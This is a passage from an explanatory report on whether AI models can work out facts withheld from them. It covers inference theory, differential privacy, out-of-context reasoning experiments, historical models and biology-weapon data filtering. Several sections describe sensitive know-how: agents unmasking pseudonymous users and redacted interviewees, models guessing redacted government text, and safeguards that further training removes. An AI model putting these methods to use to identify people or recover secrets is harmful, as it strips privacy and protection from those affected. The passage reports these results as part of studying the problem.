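*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), written in June after the order to Anthropic, describes two approaches officials could take. They can restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The exclusions for public information follow the first approach, and the Atomic Energy Act is closer to the second. Hoefer sees a serious case for both. Controlling what everyone can get elsewhere costs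 American companies a lot and achieves little, but a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late. He expects agencies to drift towards the second approach because it is easier to administer. Under the first, officials would have to know what every other model can already do in order to judge what a synthesis adds.

The constitutional objection is that the First Amendment protects people who gather public facts and publish what they conclude. American courts have generally been very reluctant to stop a publication in advance, and the injunction against *The Progressive* is a weak precedent because the case ended before an appeals court ruled. A model has no right to free speech, but a ban on its answers could also restrict journalists who use it to write articles, and they do have that right. First Amendment protection for a model's weights is more doubtful, because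 the weights are numbers that run a machine and people can hardly read them as speech.

Courts would probably uphold a narrow law against giving people detailed weapon designs if it required knowledge of the likely harm, but they would probably strike down a general ban on drawing sensitive conclusions from public facts, because it would cover much of journalism and scholarship. The government might avoid part of this problem by regulating how companies provide models instead of what people may publish, but courts would still have to decide how far that restricts users' speech.

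Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments should perhaps focus on later steps, as Phillips did when he used his design to argue for better protection of plutonium.

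## When can a withheld fact be worked out from what remains?

Whether a model can work out a withheld fact depends on how closely that fact is connected to everything else the model receives. Let S be the withheld fact, such as a patient's name or a warship's position, and let X be everything that still reaches the model through training, the context or retrieval. A reasoner gives each possible value of S a probability, P(S), before seeing X and updates it to P(S|X) afterwards.

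A model that receives S itself can be certain of it. Under an input restriction, a perfect reasoner falls back to P(S|X) but no further. Deleting S does not change P(S|X), because deleting the warship's position from a database leaves the port schedules and the sailors' posts as they were. X gives nothing away only if

P(S|X) = P(S)

for every possible S and X. Statisticians then call S and X independent, and only independence gives full protection.

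Independence has to hold for X as a whole. Suppose a secret meeting takes place on day S of a 365-day year. A clerk picks a random number R from 1 to 365, then writes R in one file and S + R in another, subtracting 365 if the sum is over 365. Each number is random on its own and reveals nothing about S, but anyone who has both files can work out the date. An agency that checked each file separately would find it independent of the secret, and could still give the secret away by releasing both.

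### Adding up clues

Most real records shift the odds a little without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the clue is if a guess is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a hospital removes the name from a note about one of a town's 10,000 residents, and a reader guesses that the patient is a particular neighbour. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The note mentions that the patient keeps bees, which is true of the neighbour and, in this unusual town, of one in ten other residents. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10. If every further clue is equally informative, the probability rises like this:

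| Clues | Odds that the guess is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 9,999 | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 9,999 | 91% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 to 9,999 | 99% |

If each of the six clues is in a separate document, a reviewer who checks the documents one at a time would see nothing sensitive. Each clue alone raises the probability only from 0.01% to 0.1%, so the reviewer would reasonably release them all. To judge the risk better, the reviewer would have to know which clues the reader already has, because the same clue raises the probability from 9% to 50% for someone who has three others.

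Removing three of the six clues brings the probability back down to 9%, but removing only one leaves it at 91%.

The table assumes that the clues are independent given the answer, which means that once you know whether the guess is right, one clue doesn't help you predict the next. Real clues often overlap. If the note mentions a beehive and then a honey stall, the stall adds little, so six real clues would usually give less than 99%. Clues can also reveal more together than the table suggests. For example, neither of the clerk's two files helps alone, but together they settle the answer.

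### When no guesser can succeed

Fano's inequality covers the opposite case, in which too little information remains for anyone to guess reliably. It measures uncertainty in bits. A secret with 1,024 equally likely values has 10 bits of uncertainty, because ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to find it. H(S|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for somebody who has X. If |S| is the number of possible values, then

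P(error) ≥ (H(S|X) − 1) / log₂|S|

Suppose X reveals 4 of the 10 bits, leaving 6. Any guesser will then be wrong at least (6 − 1)/10, or half, of the time. This bound holds for every method of guessing and any amount of computing power, so a more capable model cannot beat it. This makes it the best theoretical case for withholding information.

The bound is often pessimistic. If the 4 bits narrow the secret down to 64 equally likely values, the best guess is right only 1 time in 64. But H(S|X) is an average. A set of notes might identify 40% of patients completely and reveal nothing about the others, which also comes to 4 bits on average. The bound also assumes a single guess. Someone who can check guesses, for instance by trying passwords on a login page, would need at most 64 attempts to find the secret in the first example.

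Nobody can calculate H(S|X) for a training set taken from the web, because that would require knowing every statistical connection between the secret and billions of pages. Fano's inequality is therefore most useful when somebody knows how the secret was generated, for example because they picked it at random.

### Facts that are expensive to find

Neither calculation accounts for how hard it is to work something out. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and recovering the primes from it is exceptionally hard, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. A number has only one set of prime factors, so the public key completely determines the private key. In the notation above, H(S|X) is zero, so Fano's inequality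 offers no protection.

The difficulty of finding the private key protects it. Most people can multiply 53 by 61 on paper and get 3,233, but to find those two factors from 3,233 they would have to try one prime after another. For numbers with hundreds of digits, even the best published methods for ordinary computers take an enormous amount of work. Bryan (2026) writes in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?* that such encryption works because factoring large numbers is "currently hard to solve", and considers language models well suited to attacking it.

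Factoring large numbers has been getting easier. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor a larger one, of 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors, so anyone can check the result with a single multiplication. Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or 30 years' work for one graphics chip, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on these chips, but did not discover a new method.

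In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, an older size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

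Anthropic and OpenAI describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say they "have always existed". Protection that relies on a problem being hard to solve therefore weakens as models improve, even if nobody breaks a rule or leaks a document. It can also fail retroactively, because somebody can store encrypted files today and read them once a better method is found. A developer takes the same risk if it withholds a fact and relies on that fact being too hard for today's models to derive.

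### The goal that useful databases cannot meet

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set a demanding goal for statistical databases, which publish totals and averages but keep individual records private. He wanted access to such a database to reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. In the terms used above, the published figures should leave P(S|X) unchanged for every personal secret S, whatever else the reader knows.

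In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can guarantee that it won't help reveal a person's secrets if there is no limit on what others know from elsewhere. Her paper *Differential Privacy* gives the example of a database of women's average heights by nationality. Suppose a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and somebody knows that the American radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells them very little until they look up the average in the database and work out her exact height. They can do this even if the database has no record of Gross, so deleting her record would not have protected her.

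The proof turns the example into a general recipe. A useful database answers some questions whose answers the user could not have predicted. Call those answers w. Somebody who knows the data picks a secret, y, and computes from w a random-looking string of bits, r, of the same length. They then give out instructions for computing r from w, together with y ⊕ r, which is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. Without the database, y ⊕ r looks like random noise. With it, a user can look up w, compute r and flip the same bits back:

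(y ⊕ r) ⊕ r = y

In the height example, y is Terry Gross's height, r is the Lithuanian average, and the hint is the two-inch difference. Adding noise to the published answers doesn't prevent the attack if they stay roughly right, because a technique called a fuzzy extractor can recover the same r from slightly different answers. A database that published nothing, or only random numbers, would meet Dalenius's goal but be useless.

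Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave a fuller proof and concluded that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but a database's legitimate user and its attacker may be the same person. The goal can't be met by relying on the attack to require too much computation either, because if the secret is easy to find in the full data, the attack also takes little computation.

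The same reasoning applies to a language model. People use it because it has learned things they could not have predicted, and they can put any hint they like into its context, so no developer can promise that a useful model will never help anyone work out a withheld fact. But the theorem shows only that a damaging hint exists, not that anybody has it. Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived". The hint in the proof comes from somebody who already knows the secret, and few people could have compared Terry Gross's height with the average Lithuanian woman's so exactly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that most withheld facts will leak.

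### What differential privacy promises

Dwork and her colleagues replaced Dalenius's goal with differential privacy, which limits how much difference any one person's record can make. Let K be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes an answer, with some randomness. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by at most one record, and any set of possible answers T,

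Pr[K(D₁) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ T]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish its number of diabetic patients while hiding whether any particular patient is one of them. One patient can change the count by at most 1. Dwork shows that it is enough to add random noise whose typical size is this maximum change divided by the privacy parameter ε. With ε at 0.1, the published count would be wrong by about 10 on average, which hardly matters to somebody studying thousands of patients.

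This guarantee is narrower than Dalenius's. Dwork writes that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but the person's own record will not cause it. An insurer that consults the database is almost equally likely to refuse Terry Gross whether or not she is in it. The insurer might still refuse her because of what it learns about people like her. Somebody with the right hint can also still work out her height, because one woman's record hardly affects the average height of Lithuanian women.

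Differential privacy is meant to let researchers learn about populations, so it does not hide general knowledge. Its guarantee weakens quickly as more records contain the same information. Adding or removing c records can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^(εc). With ε at 0.1, that limit is 1.105 for one record and about 22,000 for 100 records, which is too high to protect anything in practice. Differential privacy would therefore do little to keep a model from learning how a virus spreads, because thousands of documents describe it.

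Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that privacy remains hard to protect even when an organisation has solved the problems people usually blame for its loss: poor control over who gets information, where it goes or what recipients use it for. A hospital could enforce every contract and access rule it has and still reveal a patient's illness through the statistics it meant to publish.

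### Harmless tables

Designers of classified databases faced the same difficulty. A multilevel database holds records at several levels of classification and shows each user only what their clearance allows. The "inference problem" is that users can deduce higher-level facts from the lower-level data they can see. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a US government report from the 1990s, stress that users can do this without breaking through a security mechanism. A secret can therefore get out even when the software enforces every permission correctly.

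*Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from a journal of the National Security Agency, describes an invented case. An office called XYZ specialises in Russian, and the connection between the office and that specialty is confidential. Users without a clearance see a cover story that gives the specialty only as "Language". To be usable, the entry also includes the office's real phone number, which is unclassified. A curious user can find the people who share that number in the phone book, then look up their education records, which are also unclassified. If they all studied Russian, the user can infer the specialty that the cover story was meant to hide.

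The article turns this into a test that a computer can run before anyone enters any data. It treats each table as a link between two kinds of information and looks for routes from the office to its specialty:

office → specialty (confidential)

office → phone number → employee → specialty (unclassified)

A route is as highly classified as the most highly classified table on it. If the direct route is confidential but a longer one is unclassified, the design may leak information. The remedy here is to give the phone number a cover story too. The article favors blocking such routes only where security is at risk, rather than imposing strict design rules on everyone, because strict rules can drive people away from secure systems.

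The test finds only routes inside the database. Ashby and colleagues note that many researchers make a "closed-world assumption", under which both the clues and the conclusion must be in the database. They consider this unrealistic because an adversary will also use expert knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. The objection was already serious when the adversary was a curious employee with a few years' experience, but it is much more serious when the user is a language model trained on a large part of the web, which has far more outside knowledge than any employee. Even if an agency deleted every unclassified route from its tables, the routes through public text would remain.

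Ashby and colleagues also distinguish leaks by how certain the conclusion is. In some, a user can prove the secret from the visible data alone. In others, the proof needs an extra assumption, or the data only make the secret seem more likely than the agency will accept. The Office XYZ example falls just short of proof because an office full of Russian graduates could be working on something else, so a rule that blocked only proofs would miss it.

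### Derivable, hinted and arbitrary facts

How much protection withholding gives depends on which of three kinds of fact is at stake.

Derivable facts follow from mathematics or general science. The prime factors of a public number are derivable, and so are many of the steps in designing a weapon. The more general knowledge a model has, the more of these facts it can in principle derive, and a developer cannot remove that knowledge without removing much of what makes the model useful. The only protection left is the amount of work the derivation takes. Experiments can measure how far today's models get, but a failure to derive a fact this year is only weak evidence that next year's models will fail too.

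The remaining records contain clues to other facts, such as the identity of a patient in a masked note, the specialty of office XYZ and the position of a warship. A model that had only textbooks could not work out the warship's position, because no scientific law determines it. Protection depends on how many clues are left and how strong they are. Removing clues helps, but it is hard to know when to stop. Ashby and colleagues describe an army that classifies its full list of units to hide its fighting strength. If it withheld only the combat units, somebody might estimate their strength from the communications units that support them.

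An arbitrary fact, such as a randomly generated password or a test date drawn by lot, is independent of everything else the model receives, so withholding it gives full protection. A more capable model is no better at guessing it than a weak one.

An arbitrary fact can become derivable when somebody releases something connected to it. The primes behind an RSA key are arbitrary when a computer picks them at random, but they become derivable once the owner publishes their product. People are also bad at making arbitrary choices. They build passwords from birthdays and pets' names. If a developer always tests its models two weeks before a release, anyone who knows the release date can work out the test date.

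## Do AI models work out facts that were withheld from them?

A developer that deletes a hazardous fact from its training data usually leaves indirect evidence of it, for example in descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts to test whether a model could combine such evidence to recover the missing fact. The model had to answer from what it had learned in training, with none of the evidence in its context and without writing out its reasoning. Researchers call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning.

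### Finding Paris from distances

In one of their five tasks, the researchers gave a real city a code name, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on its distance and direction from other cities. One training example put it 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and another put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. Each distance places the city on a circle around the known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is right. Working out that this city is Paris therefore requires combining several examples.

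The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model could not simply learn what was nearby. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres and rounded the results. They hid five cities, with 5,045 training examples for each, and repeated the experiment with ten copies of the model.

When asked what City 50337 was, the copies named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five cities. They also gave 57% probability to the right local dish when the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To do this, a model has to connect the code name to the country, and the country to its food.

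The conditions were favourable, though. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only very famous cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They also told the model that it worked for a GPS company that gives cities code numbers, so it did not have to guess what kind of thing City 50337 was.

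GPT-3.5's results on the other four tasks were mixed:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | Whether a biased coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time | Every model preferred 80%, but models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a named function | The rule, such as *x* + 14 | Models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
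| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

The coin result is impressive because telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training document contained only one. The researchers used the strength of each model's preferences to identify which coin it had trained on, and were right in 22 of 24 cases. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, so the ability may grow with scale, although the models could also differ in other ways.

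GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the relevant examples in its context instead of fine-tuning it on them. It named the cities no better than it would have without the examples. It still could not write out any reasoning, and a current model that can would probably solve the puzzle easily. The fine-tuning result is more worrying for anyone trying to supervise a model, because they would see only distances in the training data and "Paris" in the answer, and could not watch the model draw the conclusion.

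### From descriptions to behaviour

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can recognise something that it has only read about. The researchers used three fictitious chatbots, two from an earlier study and one of their own. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, which described its behaviour but contained no examples of it. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked for the chatbot's name.

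GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin after a series of German replies. It struggled with Albatross, and was less likely to answer "Axolotl" after the vowel-heavy replies than before them. GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. Copies without the fine-tuning never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, so the Pangolin result depended on the descriptions. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. The copy that had learned about Axolotl picked up this pattern more strongly than one that had not.

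Models can also describe habits that nobody described to them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then say that its code was insecure. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave in other ways as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

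These results may have a simpler explanation than what most people would call reasoning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, along with one in which a model learns to prefer risky or safe choices. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They recorded what the add-on contributed to the model's internal states on text from the task and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions lay along almost the same line whatever the text.

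In effect, fine-tuning had added one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that pushed the model towards a concept it already had, such as caution. When the researchers trained a steering vector directly, without the add-on, it worked about as well or better.

This account leaves some results unexplained. In the city and function tasks, an add-on confined to a single layer produced the inference, but one spread across the whole model almost completely failed to. Repeated training runs on the same function also produced quite different vectors, which is odd if they all lead to the same concept.

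But if Wang and colleagues are broadly right, the model in the city task was choosing among places it already knew. That would fit its mistake with Ankara, where it chose the more famous Turkish city instead. It would also mean that these experiments reveal little about facts a model has no concept for yet, such as an unpublished step in making a weapon.

The main limit of all this work is that the researchers wrote the training data to contain the clues. Each hidden city had more than 5,000 examples on a single subject in much the same format. If a developer deleted a fact from a pretraining collection, the remaining traces might be a few sentences in unrelated documents among billions of pages. Treutlein and colleagues accept this point, and in 2024 they thought it unlikely that models of the time could infer anything dangerous in this way, but they add that the variety of pretraining data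 might make inference easier. The experiments also used models from 2023 to 2025, which are much weaker than current ones, so a current model might succeed where they failed.

### Clues in the context

A model needs far fewer clues when the clues are in its context. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, occupation, income and location. GPT-4's first guess matched the human annotators' labels about 85% of the time. In one of the researchers' examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre closely associated with Melbourne.

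AI agents with web search can now identify people from their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal web addresses. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

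This is far above the 0.34% that Jiang and colleagues reached with masked hospital notes, but the Hacker News users were easier to identify. They had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were not trying to hide, and the summaries still mentioned employers and universities. The agent could also check its guesses online. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

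To find out how much the language model itself contributed, the researchers replaced the web search with a fixed set of candidate LinkedIn profiles. Software first picked the profiles most similar to each user's posts, and a language model then compared the best candidates in detail. The researchers set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. It identified 45.1% of users, compared with 4.4% without the detailed comparison and 0.1% for an older matching method that used no language model. On the harder task of matching accounts from different film discussion groups on Reddit, it identified only 2.8%.

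Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on real redacted text, Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some details to protect the scientists. The agent appeared to correctly identify 9 of the 33 who had talked about their past research, though nobody could fully verify the matches. Lermen's team agrees with Staab's that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator. But an investigator would need hours for each person, which used to protect most people who post under a pseudonym.

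### Guessing what is under the black box

*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) argues that government secrets are exposed in a similar way. The US government often releases classified documents with black boxes over the parts that are still secret. Language models learn by predicting missing text from the text around it, and a black box leaves the rest of the sentence readable. The box also shows how long the hidden passage is, sometimes to the exact number of characters.

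A foreign intelligence service could fine-tune a model on stolen documents and earlier official releases. The model might then pick up habits that officials do not know they have, such as using certain adjectives for one kind of technology. The exercise would be worthwhile even if most of the model's guesses were wrong, because analysts could discard the bad ones and investigate the rest. Klein suggests that agencies use models to attack their own documents before releasing them. He also recommends a Canadian practice of replacing the hidden passage with a short description in square brackets, so readers cannot tell how long it was.

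Klein gives no figures for how often a model would guess correctly. The test would be easy to run, because agencies sometimes re-release a document with fewer redactions, and the newer version contains the answers. An intelligence service that ran it would have little reason to publish the results.

In 2023, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus tested whether language models could name the people in anonymised Swiss court rulings. The models did well on Wikipedia articles with the names removed, but even the best ones struggled with the rulings. People with a Wikipedia article are usually famous, and the models had probably been trained on the original articles, so they may have relied more on memory than on inference. Those models are now three years old and could not search the web as an agent can, so the people in the rulings are probably easier to identify than the study suggested.

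Klein's idea that a model could find clues too subtle for people has a precedent in medicine. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. On chest X-rays, the models' AUC scores were between 91 and 99, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Neither body size nor disease explained the result. The models could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that nobody could recognise them as X-rays.

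A hospital that deletes race from its records therefore still leaves evidence of race in the images, and would not know what else to remove. But these models were trained on images labelled with the patient's race. Without any labels, they could not have learned which patterns went with which group.

### Facts that nobody had written down

When a model produces a withheld fact, it may have read it in a document that the filter missed. This can't explain a mathematical result that did not exist before. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a genuine conceptual advance. The model introduced some small new abstractions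 rather than only searching by brute force, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

The disproof is strong evidence that a capable model can derive a fact that was in none of its training documents. This does not extend to arbitrary facts, such as a randomly generated password. The disproof is also not quite a test of withholding, because OpenAI's model could use everything that mathematicians had published on related problems, whereas a developer that filters out a subject removes much of the surrounding literature along with the fact.

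Historical models come closer to testing this. Researchers train them from scratch on text from before a cut-off year, which withholds every later discovery and leaves only the clues that people wrote down at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that merely telling an ordinary model to behave as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove what it learned about later years.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding version of the test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. According to Zhang, who draws on a report in *Nature*, several teams have built historical models this year, and the results have mostly been disappointing. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on text from before 1900 and described to it some experiments that led to modern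 physics. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But the model usually failed, and seemed to imitate the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. They tested whether models of this kind could learn to program, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. The models were given a few short programs as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. They solved some, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message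 by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly with size but remained far behind models trained on the web.

Keeping later facts out of these models is difficult. An earlier version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. These facts could not be worked out from anything written by 1930, so they must have leaked into the training data, for example through a misdated book or a modern editor's footnote. A leak would be harder to identify if the fact could be derived from earlier texts. If Talkie had explained nuclear fission, researchers would have had to rule out a leak before calling it a rediscovery.

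Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to prevent leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps and publishers' details, and when they fine-tuned the model to answer questions, they limited the answers almost entirely to words from the historical source passage. To check the cut-off, they measured how well several models predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models did worse on events after their cut-offs, while an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, did about equally well across the whole period. The historical models' drop is to be expected for events such as wars and elections, which depend on far more than anyone had written down in advance.

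The failures in physics are weaker evidence, because the historical models are not very capable. Luo and colleagues found that Talkie correctly answered 55.8% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. The questions use modern language, which puts Talkie at a disadvantage, but few people would expect a model near the level of GPT-2 to discover relativity.

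In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a better model would fail too. He thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but that language models are structurally incapable of arriving at those assumptions because there was too little data in 1915 to suggest them. One experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues gives this some support. They trained a model on simulated planets that followed Newton's law of gravity, and the model arrived at a different wrong law for each planetary system.

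The Erdős disproof came after Zahavy's paper but does not refute it, because mathematicians already had the axioms. Even if he is right, his argument gives little reassurance to a developer that wants to withhold a weapon design, because a model could derive many of the steps from known science without inventing a new theory.

A historical model as capable as the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture would be a much better test, but there may not be enough old text to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (word fragments), which they think would be enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT of 2022.

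## Does filtering training data keep a model ignorant?

Filtering by subject removes one topic from modern text but leaves the rest, including most of the neighbouring science. The model can therefore reason from far more information than a historical model such as Talkie, and might infer some of what the filter removed.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of whether filtering training data keeps a model ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons. Training was otherwise the same, so differences in what the models know come from the filter.

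The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, rather than testing for actual weapons knowledge. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover things that somebody working on a biological weapon would probably know. The researchers built the filter using 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology, all supplied by the test's makers.

### From keywords to a new model

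The first stage of the filter is a list of keywords. A language model extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 of the hazardous-subject papers. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program then searched all 410 million documents in the pretraining collection and flagged any that contained at least two of these terms. This takes very little computation because looking up words doesn't require an AI model, and it cleared more than 91% of the documents straight away.

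Keyword matching doesn't account for context, so it also flags hospital leaflets and ordinary biology lectures. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples scores each flagged document between 0 and 1. The researchers removed every document that scored above 0.0105, so a flagged document stayed in only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless.

The last step is to train a new model on what remains. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a phase with more scientific text. The researchers repeated some text for the filtered models so that they trained on as much as the unfiltered one. In one version, they also replaced removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, which kept plenty of harmless biology in the data.

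The whole filtering pipeline, including building the classifier, added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. Training the new model is the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, a small sum for a large AI company. A leading model costs far more to train, so a company has a strong reason not to train a second, unfiltered copy just to measure the filter's effect.

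### Scores near chance

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored over 50% when given the answers without the questions. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others.

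| Filter | Hazardous biology, alternatives visible | Hazardous biology, alternatives hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords in pretraining, both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the models could see the alternative answers, the best filter only halved the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing, from 18 points to 9. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the researchers hid the alternatives, so some of the remaining advantage is probably skill at multiple-choice tests. But a model may also recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced.

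The filtered models lost little general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects. They did about as well as before on its high-school and college biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the documents did so little damage and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

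However, the unfiltered model did not know very much. The researchers stopped training it once it scored 50% on the original test, which is fairly close to chance. A current model scores much higher without filtering, and might still score well above chance after the same filtering.

Anthropic's study of weapons text found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct only for the margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on harmless science, programming and prose did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy.

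Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising hazardous documents. A large language model with written instructions did best on invented test documents, but running it on the whole collection would have taken too much compute. When they used it to double-check what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged, the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge went up slightly instead of down. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents. So a developer cannot choose a filter only by how well it sorts test documents, and may have to train models to find out which filter works.

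### Further training and text in the context

Filtering is particularly attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens from the hazardous-subject papers. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model failed more than ten times sooner. One also wore off after further training on harmless text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

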